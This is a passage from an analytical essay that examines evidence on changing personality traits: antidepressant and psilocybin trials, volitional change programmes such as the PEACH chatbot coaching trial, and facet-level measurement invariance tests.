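| Neuroticism | Psychological items, Beck Anxiety Inventory | 0.62 | .002 |
| Neuroticism | All three | 0.53 | .01 |
| Psychological items, Hamilton depression scale | Neuroticism | 0.44 | .03 |
| Psychological items, Hamilton anxiety scale | Neuroticism | 0.10 | .65 |
| Psychological items, Beck Anxiety Inventory | Neuroticism | 0.46 | .02 |

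In the reanalysis, paroxetine's effect on neuroticism remained after every adjustment, but in two of the three reverse tests, its effect on psychological symptoms also remained after adjustment for neuroticism. This weakens the case that paroxetine relieves depression by reducing neuroticism. That explanation fits a 2009 finding by Tang and colleagues that the drug's advantage on total depression scores was no longer significant after they controlled for neuroticism (P = .46).

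A single variable could produce the two-way pattern. Suppose paroxetine reduced general distress, and the neuroticism answers and symptom ratings were both noisy measures of it. Controlling for one would then remove only part of the drug's effect on the other. Neuroticism and the psychological symptoms correlated at about .45 at week 8. If the drug's effect on each was around 0.74, an effect of a little under 0.5 should remain after adjustment in either direction, which is close to several of the values in the table. This explanation fits the placebo group less well, though, because a general fall in distress should have reduced neuroticism there too.

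### Switching, relapse and people who were not depressed

After week 8 the researchers told patients which pills they had been taking, and the placebo patients could switch to paroxetine. *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that those who switched had changed little in neuroticism and extraversion over eight weeks of placebo and changed much more over eight weeks of paroxetine. This compares the same people on both treatments, but they knew when they were getting the real drug, and anyone who had recovered on placebo had less reason to switch.

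Tang and colleagues also followed patients who had responded to treatment. Among the 69 paroxetine responders, a count reported in Medical Xpress' *Antidepressant Can Change Patient's Personality* (2009), those whose neuroticism had fallen more were less likely to relapse (P = .003). The trial found no such link among cognitive therapy responders (P = .86). At most, it shows that changes in neuroticism explained why patients treated with the drug did not relapse, though Roberts cites it as showing this for treated patients generally. Even for the drug, a larger fall in neuroticism might simply mark a more complete recovery. The null result for cognitive therapy is also weak evidence, because it rests on fewer than 60 people.

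The effects of cognitive therapy were harder to separate from the relief of depression. The therapy reduced neuroticism more than placebo did, but the difference was no longer significant after Tang and colleagues controlled for depression (P = .14). Its effect on extraversion remained, according to NIMH.

If people without depression take the drug, lifted depression cannot explain any change in their personality. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports a randomized trial of escitalopram, another SSRI, in healthy parents, siblings and children of people with depression. The drug had no major direct effect on neuroticism. The researchers had recruited relatives because they expected them to score high on neuroticism, but the volunteers had low to medium scores. The result may therefore be only weak evidence for the state-artifact view, since a drug that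 reduces high neuroticism might do little for people who have little of it. Schalet and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Brian Knutson and co-workers in which paroxetine did reduce negative emotion generally.

### Psilocybin and openness

Openness barely changed in the 2017 review, which is partly why a claim about psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in some mushrooms, attracted attention. In 2011 Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported that openness rose in healthy volunteers after a high dose, mainly in those who described a mystical experience. Other laboratory studies have since found increases.

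*Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports a trial in which researchers gave psilocybin to patients whose depression had resisted other treatments. Three months later, the patients' neuroticism was lower, and their extraversion and openness were higher. Of the 30 personality facets measured, 11 had changed. The trial was open-label, so everyone knew they were getting psilocybin, and it had no comparison group.

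Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) analysed a later controlled trial of 59 patients with depression in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*. Thirty patients received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, three weeks apart, and took placebo capsules every day for six weeks. The other 29 received two 1 mg doses, too small to have much effect, and took escitalopram every day. Both groups had psychological support throughout, and all patients heard the same music on dosing days.

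By week 6, neuroticism had fallen by 0.63 points in the psilocybin group and 0.38 in the escitalopram group. Openness had risen by 0.23 points with psilocybin and 0.28 with escitalopram. Weiss and colleagues had predicted that openness would rise only with psilocybin, since earlier pooled studies of antidepressants had found no reliable change in it. They suggest that the psychological support may have raised openness in both groups, in which case psilocybin may not have caused the increase in its group.

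No trait differed significantly between the groups, and all the differences had effect sizes of 0.20 or less. The treatments may still differ in their effects, because a trial with about 30 people per group can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.7 or more. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, a 2026 review, describes the changes as wider under psilocybin, presumably because introversion fell significantly in that group (by 0.38 points) but not in the other (by 0.20 points). That doesn't show a significant difference between the groups, and Weiss and colleagues found none.

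The changes were also smaller in the controlled trial, where extraversion rose by 0.27 standard deviations and openness by 0.22, compared with 0.72 and 0.44 in the open-label trial. Weiss and colleagues think the open-label patients may have had more room to change because they were sicker, and may have expected more because they knew what they were getting.

Before treatment, patients rated how much improvement they expected from each drug, from 0 to 100. In the escitalopram group, each extra point of expected improvement was associated with an extra fall of 0.01 in neuroticism. A 40-point difference in expectation therefore corresponded to a difference of about 0.4 in how far neuroticism fell, as much as the group's average change. According to the statistical model, neuroticism would not have fallen significantly if patients had expected no improvement, but this is an extrapolation because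 every patient expected some. Expectations made no detectable difference in the psilocybin group. Weiss and colleagues speculate that the psilocybin experience may be dramatic enough to override them. Most patients on a high dose could presumably tell which group they were in, so the blinding was weak.

Six months after the trial, with 46 patients still responding, neuroticism was lower than at the start by 0.47 points in the psilocybin group and 0.46 in the escitalopram group. Openness was no longer significantly higher in either group. A 2025 study without a control group, *Moderating factors in psilocybin-assisted treatment affecting mood and personality*, found that neuroticism fell by about 0.37 standard deviations and stayed down for three months, while openness rose by less than 0.1 just after the dose and the gain did not last. Participants' anxiety symptoms also fell after the dose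 and then partly returned, but neuroticism did not rise with them, which is a small piece of evidence against the state artifact. Of the four studies of treatment for substance use in the 2024 review, two found an increase in openness, and neither increase lasted.

### What moved the scores

A randomized comparison with placebo can show that paroxetine changes how depressed patients answer a neuroticism questionnaire, but not that neuroticism itself affects anything, such as the risk of relapse, because all of these treatments are probably fat-handed. Paroxetine, psilocybin and every kind of psychotherapy also improve mood, and each could do so directly rather than by changing neuroticism. NIMH also raises the possibility that SSRIs act on a third factor that underlies both neuroticism and depression.

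Roberts says he is asked at every talk what the active ingredient of therapy is, and he has no answer. If therapies with different theories and exercises produce the same change, the cause may be a feature they all share. Each may also work in its own way, and the studies were too small to show it. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Neuroticism Interventions for the General Public*, a preprint, reports that many programmes mix strategies chosen ad hoc, so even a successful trial reveals little about which of them worked. With a drug, researchers know what is in the pill, but not how it changes people's answers to personality questionnaires.

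Schalet and colleagues used questionnaires from intake and week 8 only, so they couldn't tell whether neuroticism or depression had changed first. Measuring both weekly in a few hundred patients could show whether neuroticism tends to fall before mood improves, at the same time or afterward. If it fell afterward, that would count against the idea that drugs relieve depression by changing personality. If it fell first, that would support the idea, although a third factor that acted faster on neuroticism than on mood would produce the same order.

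## Programs in which people try to change a chosen trait

The patients in the clinical trials wanted relief from depression or anxiety, and their trait scores changed along the way. Over roughly the past decade, psychologists have also recruited people who were not ill, asked them which trait they would like to change, and given them exercises for it. Recruiting healthy volunteers largely avoids the state artifact. But someone who signs up to become more outgoing hopes to see that change, and most of these studies rely on the volunteers' own reports of whether they changed.

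Volunteers for these programs are easy to find. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 85 to 95 percent of people say on questionnaires that they want to move toward the socially desirable end of each Big Five trait. When researchers ask an open question instead, about two thirds mention something they want to change.

### From wishes to plans

Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two 16-week randomized experiments. Participants first went through a Big Five questionnaire and marked, on a five-point scale, how much more or less of each behaviour they wanted to show (described in Good Medicine, 2015, a health blog). In both experiments, people who wanted more of a trait tended to increase on it, in their self-ratings and in their daily behaviour related to the trait.

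The researchers couldn't assign wishes at random, so this link could have other explanations. People who score low on a trait usually have the strongest wish to increase it, so regression to the mean could account for some of their gains. Hudson and colleagues mention a study by Robinson and co-workers in which people's goals did not predict how they changed over a year.

Hudson and Fraley randomly assigned some participants to get help changing a trait. In the first experiment, these participants wrote briefly about what attaining the change would look like and set themselves three goals a week, but they changed no more than the control group. In the second, the researchers coached participants to name specific steps, such as phoning a particular friend and inviting them to lunch, and to write implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if I'm in situation X, then I will do Y".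 This group gained more than the control group in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The British Psychological Society described the changes as "very modest".

Specific plans may work better than vague ones, and Hudson and colleagues later complained that many of the goals people wrote for themselves were too vague to check (one was "be more social"). But Hudson and Fraley never randomly assigned people to one programme or the other, and with one success and one failure, chance could also explain the difference.

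### Accepting a challenge and completing it

Hudson and colleagues next gave participants ready-made goals instead of having them write their own. The 377 participants, students in personality psychology courses at two American universities, filled in Soto and John's 60-item inventory every week for 15 weeks. At the start they chose which traits to work on. Emotional stability (60 percent) and extraversion (53 percent) were the most popular, and 19 percent chose agreeableness.

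Each week, students accepted one to four challenges from a list of 50 per trait, and a week later they reported how often they had completed them. The challenges started easy and became harder. Someone working on extraversion might begin by saying hello to a stranger and end up organizing an event. An easy challenge for conscientiousness was to organize the app icons on a phone. Emotional stability was harder to turn into tasks because people can't simply stop feeling angry at will, so the researchers used activities that earlier studies had linked to better mood, such as exercise, meditation and keeping a journal.

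Students who completed more challenges grew more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability, but not in agreeableness, and they grew slightly less in openness. In the fitted model, a student who completed no extraversion challenges would decline by 0.04 standard deviations a month, while one who completed two a week would gain 0.05 a month, or 0.17 over the semester. But students who chose extraversion completed only about 16 challenges on average over the semester, and the same linear model gives a total gain of only about 0.03 for that number.

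Accepting challenges did not help by itself. Among students who had completed the same number, those who had accepted more tended to do worse on every trait except openness. Hudson and colleagues suggest that repeated failure may teach people that they are less extraverted than they thought, or that announcing a goal may feel like progress and weaken the motivation to pursue it. I would not put much weight on the negative effect, because the numbers of accepted and completed challenges were correlated at .83 to .94, depending on the trait. For extraversion the correlation was .90, so only 19 percent of the variance in accepted challenges was independent of completed challenges. When the researchers left completed challenges out of the model, the average effect of accepting challenges was about zero.

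The evidence about completed challenges is stronger, but it is still correlational, because students chose how many to complete. A student who was becoming more outgoing anyway, perhaps because of new flatmates, would find it easier to introduce themselves to strangers and would report more completions. The analysis can't distinguish this from an effect of the challenges, because it used the total for the semester to predict growth over the same semester.

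Hudson and colleagues argue that placebo effects are an unlikely explanation, since every student received the programme and merely taking part did not predict growth. This rules out a placebo effect from signing up but not one from completing challenges, and they concede that students may have believed they were changing because they saw themselves complete them. To test this, they propose giving some people "placebo challenges", tasks that should have no effect on the trait, and comparing the results.

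### When the researcher chooses the trait

In the studies so far, people worked on traits they wanted to change, so the desire to change and the exercises always occurred together. Hudson separated them in a 2021 study by comparing people who had chosen the trait they worked on with people who had not. *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*, a press release from Hudson's university, Southern Methodist University, opens with the question of whether a company could make an employee more conscientious even if the employee didn't want to be.

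Hudson writes on a university blog that asking people to organize their homes, start assignments early or plan their days apparently made them more conscientious over time, whether or not they had chosen to change that trait. Emotional stability was unlikely to improve without the person's commitment. In Medical Xpress' *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation?* (2021), Hudson argues that people can raise their conscientiousness through mechanical acts like cleaning a room, so motivation hardly matters as long as they do the tasks. SMU published both texts.

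The conscientiousness result is evidence against one form of wishful reporting, because people who never asked to change have less reason to imagine that they did. But it may also reflect how closely the tasks resemble the questionnaire. One item in Soto and John's inventory reads "is systematic, likes to keep things in order". Someone who has spent weeks tidying their home because they were told to can truthfully agree more strongly with that item, even if nothing else about them has changed.

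The tasks for emotional stability are much less similar to the questionnaire items that measure it. When Hudson and colleagues asked undergraduate assistants in the earlier study to judge which trait each challenge was for, they agreed with the researchers 42 percent of the time for emotional stability and 87 percent for the other traits. A participant who doesn't know what a walk is supposed to do has no particular reason to report feeling calmer afterwards. So the failure of these tasks without commitment could mean that people have to be motivated in order to change their emotions, as Hudson thinks, or that the gains reported in other studies depend partly on knowing what the exercise is for.

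*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* is another small trial that fixed the trait in advance. It recruited 38 people with multiple sclerosis and 22 healthy older adults, and compared coaching with a waitlist. After 12 weeks, with 44 of the 60 participants remaining, conscientiousness was higher in the coached group than on the waitlist (P = .015). The trial found no effect on neuroticism, depression or anxiety, which makes a general lift in mood an unlikely explanation. The large effect size of 0.93 describes change within the coached group, so it is not comparable with a difference between groups.

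### Three months with a chatbot

The largest trial of this kind tested a smartphone app called PEACH, short for "personality coach". In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) enrolled 1,523 adults who wanted to change a trait, were not in psychotherapy and had passed a mental health screening. Each participant chose to raise or lower one of the Big Five traits, but nobody could choose to become less emotionally stable, which left nine goals. The most common were to lower negative emotionality (27 percent), raise conscientiousness (26 percent) and raise extraversion (25 percent).

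*Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants talked to a chatbot twice a day for three months. The chatbot gave them information, tasks, feedback and encouragement based on four principles from psychotherapy research. It made them aware of the gap between their current and desired personality, drew on their existing strengths, prompted them to reflect on why they behave as they do, and had them practise new behaviour.

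Stieger and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to wait a month before starting. People who had begun coaching changed more than those still waiting. The table gives the changes in the desired direction, as rated by participants and by observers (friends, relatives or partners).

| Goal | Self-report, d | Observer report, d |
|---|---|---|
| Increase a trait | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Decrease a trait | 0.58 | 0.22 (not significant) |

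Both the self-reported and the observer-reported changes persisted three months after the coaching ended. But the waitlist group began coaching after one month, so the trial has a randomized comparison with untreated people only for that first month. The later results, including the follow-up, are before-and-after comparisons.

The observer reports are the best reason to think that something changed besides people's descriptions of themselves. The observer-reported effect (d = 0.35) is about two thirds of the self-reported one (d = 0.52), and some shrinkage is expected because a friend sees only part of what a person does. The friends knew about the coaching, so they may also have been looking for improvement.

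The missing effect for decreases is less of a problem than it seems. Given how many participants chose each goal, more than half of those who wanted a decrease must have wanted to reduce their negative emotionality. Hudson and colleagues note that other people find this trait hard to judge because it mostly concerns feelings. The estimates of 0.35 and 0.22 are also not far apart.

Dropout is a bigger worry. Only 874 of the 1,523 participants completed even one of the 11 weekly ratings of their behaviour and feelings. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, by Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, analysed 552 people with the three most common goals, although nearly 1,200 participants had chosen one of them. Presumably many of the others had not answered the later questionnaires. People who find coaching useless are likely to stop answering. If half the sample had left without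 changing at all, a d of 0.52 among those who stayed would average 0.26 across everyone who started. Nobody knows how much the people who left had changed, so the real figure could be higher than 0.26. A one-year follow-up found that the gains had lasted or grown, but dropout was a problem there too.

Allemand and colleagues used the weekly ratings to look for what produced the change. Each week, 679 participants rated how much they had drawn on their strengths, gained insight and practised new behaviour. When someone reported more of these than usual, their extraversion or emotional stability tended to be higher the following week, though this did not hold for conscientiousness. This sequence is better evidence than a correlation between totals. But the three ratings rose and fell together so closely that a single factor described them, so the analysis can't show which of the three mattered.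 Participants also rated their own traits, so a spell of optimism about the programme could have raised all the ratings.

### Did people's lives change too?

Traits predict how people's lives go, which is one argument for changing them. Coached participants in the PEACH trial became more satisfied with their lives as a whole and with themselves, whichever of the three common goals they had picked. The researchers also asked about satisfaction with ten areas of life. People working on conscientiousness became more satisfied with areas including work or school, health and friendships. Those working on emotional stability reported gains in areas including family, sexual relationships and their emotions. These gains were still present at the three-month follow-up, and people on the waitlist reported no change while they waited.

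Participants whose trait scores rose more also tended to gain more satisfaction. Becoming more conscientious may have made people happier at work, but a good month at work could also have made them feel more organized. Or the coaching may have raised both directly, which would make it an example of Eronen's fat-handed intervention. A friendly chatbot that writes twice a day and praises progress could make someone more content, whatever happens to their conscientiousness. Suppose coaching made some people generally more positive in how they answered questions, and that positivity correlated at 0.5 with the change in each measure. The two changes would then correlate at 0.25 without either affecting the other.

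There is some evidence for this last explanation. Gains in satisfaction correlated with changes in self-reported traits, but not with changes in observer-rated traits. If a real change in conscientiousness were improving people's working lives, we would expect participants whose friends saw the change to be more satisfied as well. But observer ratings are noisy, and change scores are noisier still because they combine the noise of two ratings, so a true but weak relationship could easily go undetected.

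Random assignment shows that coaching raised satisfaction in the first month compared with waiting, but not that the change in the trait caused the increase. To show that, researchers would need one of the usual remedies for a fat-handed intervention, such as an attention control.

### A test that is harder to talk up

Küchler and colleagues tried to avoid relying on self-report by using the Implicit Association Test, a timed word-sorting task. When the test measures extraversion, words about the participants themselves ("I", "myself") share a response key with extraverted words such as "talkative" in one block and with introverted words in another. Someone who is faster in the first block associates themselves more strongly with extraversion than with introversion. Psychologists call this association the implicit self-concept, as distinct from the explicit self-concept that questionnaires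 measure.

The 165 participants, aged 19 to 78, met in small groups for two hours a week over eight weeks. The first four sessions dealt with stress and emotions, and the last four with social skills. Participants paid a fee and got part of it back for attending. Average emotional stability on the questionnaire rose from about 2.9 to about 3.25, a gain of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Extraversion rose by about 0.2 points, more in the first half of the programme than in the second, even though only the second half targeted it. Older participants changed as much as younger ones, perhaps because they did more of the weekly exercises.

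On the word-sorting test, by contrast, implicit emotional stability did not change. Implicit extraversion rose during the first four weeks, but its further rise over the next four fell just short of significance (P = .051). Küchler and colleagues suggest that automatic associations may need more time and repetition to change. The test was also less reliable for emotional stability than for extraversion, so it was less likely to detect a change in emotional stability.

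Practice with the test is another possible explanation. If people get better at the sorting task with each attempt, the gap between the two blocks may shrink and scores may drift toward zero. The extraversion scores began at about −0.2, so this drift would look like growing extraversion. The emotional stability scores began at about 0.3 and fell slightly toward zero over the eight weeks, though not significantly. A control group that took the test on the same dates could have shown whether practice was responsible.

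Küchler and colleagues randomly assigned people to the programme or a waitlist, but they used that comparison in a separate publication about outcomes such as mindfulness and self-compassion. This paper leaves out the waitlist group because it examines processes within the people who took the programme. All the changes it reports are therefore before-and-after changes, which could include the effects of time, repeated testing and hope.

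Participants' weekly state ratings bear on the theory that changed states add up to a changed trait. The ratings rose steadily for both emotional stability and extraversion. People whose weekly emotional stability rose most also gained most on the trait questionnaire for emotional stability, but there was no such link for extraversion (0.01, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.29). Changes in weekly states did not predict changes in the implicit scores for either trait.

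The theory passed one of four tests, and that result is the easiest to explain in other ways. The weekly form and the trait questionnaire both ask how relaxed people are, so people who came to see themselves as calmer would probably rate themselves higher on both. The analysis also related the two trends over the same eight weeks, so it doesn't show that the states changed first.

### Is a programme better than wanting to change?

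*A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) pooled seven studies of such programmes, including the PEACH trial and Hudson's study of chosen and unchosen traits. The studies gave 26 effects in total, each measured as the change from before to after the programme.

| Trait | Number of effects | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
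| All traits | 26 | 0.22 | 0.005 to 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | 4 | 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Openness | 5 | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.52 |

The overall interval barely excludes zero. It is wide because the 26 effects come from only seven studies, and effects from the same participants are not independent. The average was higher at follow-up, at 0.37, but mostly because the studies with a follow-up had larger effects to begin with, averaging 0.31 at the end of the programme.

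Haehner and colleagues compare the 0.22 with two estimates of change over three months, 0.14 for people who want to change but have no programme and 0.04 for normal change. On these numbers, a programme adds about 0.08 to the change expected in people who want to change. But the interval around 0.22 easily includes 0.14, so the pooled evidence is compatible with programmes adding nothing.

Both comparison figures are rough. The 0.04 comes from a formula fitted to long-term studies, in which an average of more than four years passed between measurements:

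0.072 + 0.008 × (0.25 − 4.228) = 0.04

The formula still gives 0.038 if we put in 0 years instead of 0.25. Nearly all of the "normal change over three months" is therefore change that the formula gives for no elapsed time, not an observed quantity. The 0.14 is more reliable because it comes from studies that lasted 16 weeks, scaled down to 13. It applies to people whose wish to change was one standard deviation stronger than average. By my calculation from the same figures, participants with an average wish also showed about 0.08 of this change, and only 0.06 goes with the stronger wish.

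In three studies with 2,094 participants, Krämer and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two three-month online programmes. One helped participants change their personality toward their ideal, as the earlier programmes did, and the other helped them accept the personality they had. In both groups well-being rose, and the gap between current and ideal personality narrowed because current personality moved toward the ideal while the ideal stayed the same. This is surprising for the acceptance programme, which had not asked anyone to change. In the first study, the acceptance group's average extraversion rose from 2.80 to 2.96 by the second measurement, a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations.

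The second study added a waitlist, and the people on it changed about as much as those in either programme. Comparison with a waitlist usually makes a treatment look more effective than it is, so a programme that does no better than one probably has little effect of its own. In the third study, Krämer and colleagues compared different kinds of control group and concluded that the way they had advertised the study may partly explain the changes. Advertisements that promise personality change may attract people who are already about to change, and may lead all participants to expect and report it. Neuroticism, conscientiousness, extraversion, life satisfaction and self-esteem all changed for the better in this way.

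This doesn't refute the PEACH trial, where people on the waitlist changed less than those being coached. PEACH was more intensive than many programmes, with two conversations a day, and friends and relatives saw part of the change. But the waitlist lasted only four weeks, and people who know their coach is coming soon may put off trying until then, which would make the coached group look better by comparison. It is also hard to attribute the rest of the three-month change in PEACH to the app, because people in Krämer and colleagues' studies improved over three months without a programme.

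Researchers in this field seem to have accepted the criticism. *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026), a review, calls for randomized trials with active control groups, outcomes measured by observers and through behaviour as well as self-report, and long follow-ups. Its 22 authors include Krämer, Stieger, Haehner and Wrzus, so both people who ran the trials and people who doubted them support these recommendations. The review also suggests aiming at skills and flexible behaviour rather than only at higher or lower trait levels. It lists ethical risks including harm to participants and pressure to conform, which would matter if employers took up Hudson's finding about conscientiousness. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions*, a preprint, describes the effects of these programmes as tending "to be small and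 heterogeneous" and attributes this to designs that ignore how personality changes from day to day.

An active control would have to be as engaging and believable as the real programme. The acceptance programme came close, since it asked for similar effort over the same three months. It did as well as the self-improvement programme, which is a bad sign for the field. Identifying which parts of a programme work is even harder. All the programmes that Haehner and colleagues coded taught participants about personality, and nearly all had them set goals, so comparing them reveals little about whether either part is necessary. To find out, researchers could randomly assign the parts to the same people, week by week. Krämer and colleagues recommend this method, called micro-randomization, which would also avoid the waitlist problem because everyone in the trial would be in the programme.

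## Whether a whole trait changed or only parts of it

People who asked the PEACH chatbot to help them become more extraverted scored higher on extraversion three months later. The gain could come from all three facets of extraversion (sociability, assertiveness and energy) or from only one. If the answers share a common cause and the coaching raised it, scores on the items should rise in proportion to their loadings, as in the four-item example. Psychologists check this by testing measurement invariance, meaning whether a questionnaire relates to a trait in the same way at each time or in each group.

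### Measurement invariance step by step

The model behind the test splits each answer into three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + residual

The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose trait is at the zero point, which researchers often set at a group's average before the programme. The loading again links the trait to the answer, and the residual covers everything else that affects that answer on that day. Researchers fit this model to the answers from before and after the programme together, and add restrictions in steps:

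- **Configural invariance:** The same items belong to the trait at both times, but their loadings and intercepts may differ.
- **Metric invariance:** Each item must also have the same loading at both times, so a one-unit rise in the trait makes the same difference to the answer before and after.
- **Scalar invariance:** Each item must also keep the same intercept, while the average level of the trait may change.

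If scalar invariance holds, the average answer to an item is τ + λκ₁ before the programme and τ + λκ₂ afterwards, where τ is the intercept, λ the loading and κ the average trait level. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in the item = λ(κ₂ − κ₁)

The intercept cancels, and the trait changes by the same amount for every item, so the items' expected changes can differ only through their loadings. If the trait in the four-item example rises by 0.5, the item about speaking up should rise by 0.15. If that item rises by 0.50 instead, the model can fit this only by letting the item's intercept rise by 0.35, and scalar invariance fails.

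The preprint *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats measurement invariance as a causal claim rather than a statistical formality. If a test of scalar invariance fails in a trial, it may therefore mean that the programme affected something besides the trait it targeted.

### The PEACH trial, facet by facet

Olaru and colleagues ran this test on the 552 of PEACH's 1,523 participants who filled in the questionnaire again at the end of the programme. Of these, 168 wanted to lower their neuroticism, 140 to raise their conscientiousness and 110 to raise their extraversion, and 134 had other goals. The comparison group for each goal was everyone in the 552 who had chosen a different trait. These people received the same kind of coaching, so they were an active control group, but participants chose their own goals instead of being assigned them at random.

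To compare the models, Olaru and colleagues used the comparative fit index (CFI). It is 1 when a model misses the data by no more than chance would explain, and lower when the fit is worse:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² measures the gap between the model and the data, df (degrees of freedom) is roughly the value χ² would take if the model were true, and χ²₀ and df₀ are the same quantities for a baseline model in which the variables are unrelated. For extraversion, χ² was 58 with 40 degrees of freedom when the model let the intercepts change over time, and 123 with 44 when it held them constant. χ² − df rose from 18 to 79, and the CFI fell from .995 to .977.

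Whether a fall of 0.018 matters depends on the threshold. Olaru and colleagues chose theirs by simulating trials with known violations. Counting any fall of more than 0.002 as a failure of scalar invariance detected 73 percent of the violations and raised a false alarm in 3 percent of the trials without one. The falls for extraversion (0.018) and conscientiousness (0.013) also exceed the more common threshold of 0.01, but the fall for neuroticism was only 0.003. An ordinary significance test on the neuroticism figures gives P = .007, so the neuroticism facets probably did change unevenly, though the departure from invariance was small.

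The table gives the self-reported changes behind these results, in standard deviations from the start of the programme.

| Goal | Facet | End of programme | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower neuroticism | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Raise conscientiousness | Organization | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
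| | Responsibility | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Raise extraversion | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) |
| | Energy | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |

Extraversion is the clearest case of a trait's facets changing unevenly. A change in a single trait could produce the rises in its three facets only if sociability loaded on that trait about seven times as strongly as assertiveness. With loadings that unequal, a scale made of the three facets would have a reliability of about 0.5 at most, but Olaru and colleagues estimated 0.77. The three rises average 0.40, which on its own would look like a moderate gain in extraversion.

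Regression to the mean could also produce uneven changes. Before the coaching, people who chose extraversion scored 1.11 standard deviations below the other participants on sociability but only 0.40 below them on assertiveness and energy, so regression would raise sociability the most. But if sociability scores are about as stable as Soto and John's domain scores, that rise should be no more than about 0.2 standard deviations. Responsibility also counts against this explanation. Among people who chose conscientiousness, it started 1.14 standard deviations below the comparison group but did not rise significantly.

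Olaru and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory. The 36 percent of participants who stayed to the end were slightly more conscientious than those who left, in both self-ratings and observer ratings. Dropout may have inflated both PEACH's overall gains and sociability's lead over the other two facets.

### Single items inside a facet

Olaru and colleagues repeated the test within each facet, using its four items. Sociability, organization, productiveness and emotional volatility all changed and still passed. The sociability items, which include "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet", changed together roughly as they would if the coaching had raised one narrow trait.

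Four of the nine facets failed. Anxiety and assertiveness failed narrowly, with fit falling by 0.004 for each, while depression and responsibility failed by more, with fit falling by 0.013 for each. In the depression facet, people agreed more with "Stays optimistic after experiencing a setback" and "Feels secure, comfortable with self", but their answers to the items about feeling sad or depressed did not change significantly. Saying that coaching reduced "depression" in this group would therefore be true of the facet score but misleading about how often people felt sad. Agreement with "Feels secure, comfortable with self" also rose among people with other goals, so the coaching may improve self-acceptance whichever trait someone works on.

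In the responsibility facet, scores rose only on the item about being steady and dependable. In the assertiveness facet, they rose only on "Has an assertive personality", by 0.37 points on the five-point scale. People apparently came to see themselves as more assertive without reporting more of the behaviour that the other three items describe.

### People with other goals, and their friends

The comparison groups should have passed the test, since they were not working on the trait. But seven of the nine facets failed in these groups, and so did conscientiousness as a whole. Its CFI fell from .987 to .968 when Olaru and colleagues also held the comparison group's intercepts constant. They suggest that the coaching had side effects on parts of traits that people had not chosen. The comparison groups were also much larger than the goal groups, which makes small departures easier to detect.

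Uneven change in conscientiousness was not limited to people who wanted to be more conscientious, which makes that result harder to interpret. For extraversion, by contrast, adding the same restriction for the more than 400 people with other goals lowered the CFI by only 0.001, so the uneven rise seems specific to those who had chosen extraversion as their goal.

Friends, relatives and partners reported little of this change. They filled in a shorter inventory with two items per facet, and each participant had about 1.5 observers on average. Their ratings did not change significantly on any facet of conscientiousness or neuroticism. For people working on extraversion, observers reported no significant gain in sociability, the facet on which participants themselves reported the most change. They reported a gain of 0.40 in assertiveness by the follow-up (P = .019), but this could easily be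 chance because they rated nine facets at two later times.

Observers' ratings of neuroticism and conscientiousness passed the scalar test, but this means little, because item changes of zero are proportional to any set of loadings. Olaru and colleagues note that the observers were mostly very close to the participants (6.2 on a seven-point scale of closeness) and may have dismissed new behaviour as a temporary fluctuation.

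### Why the parts might change unevenly

The coaching may not have moved extraversion as a whole because extraversion may be a network of linked facets rather than a single trait. In that case, exercises in meeting people would raise sociability directly, and the other facets would rise only as far as the effect spread. It seems not to have spread much, since sociability was still a full standard deviation up three months after the programme, while assertiveness and energy had hardly changed. The result therefore also counts against a densely connected network, unless the links work very slowly. The data contradict a single common cause only if the programme worked entirely through it, so such a cause could still exist if the exercises taught sociability directly.

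Another explanation is that people worked on the parts they cared about. Olaru and colleagues cite a study by Sun and Goodwin (2020), in which people who could pick only three facets to change preferred sociability to assertiveness and energy, and productiveness to organization and responsibility. These preferences match the largest changes in the PEACH trial. They match less well for neuroticism, because people in the study preferred lowering depression to lowering volatility, but volatility fell more in the trial. About 60 percent of the people who chose extraversion were men and about 59 percent were single, and Olaru and colleagues speculate that many wanted to find a partner. This would explain why sociability rose most, but not why the other facets didn't rise with it, as they should have if effort on sociability had raised a common cause.

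The answers may also have changed because people came to read the questions differently, which researchers call response shift. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Recalibration:** People change their internal standards. After weeks of meeting lively strangers, someone may rate themselves as less talkative than before although they talk just as much.
- **Reprioritization:** People change how much weight they give to different parts of a trait.
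- **Reconceptualization:** People change what they take the trait to be. Someone who used to think assertive meant pushy may now take it to mean saying what they want, and agree that they are assertive.

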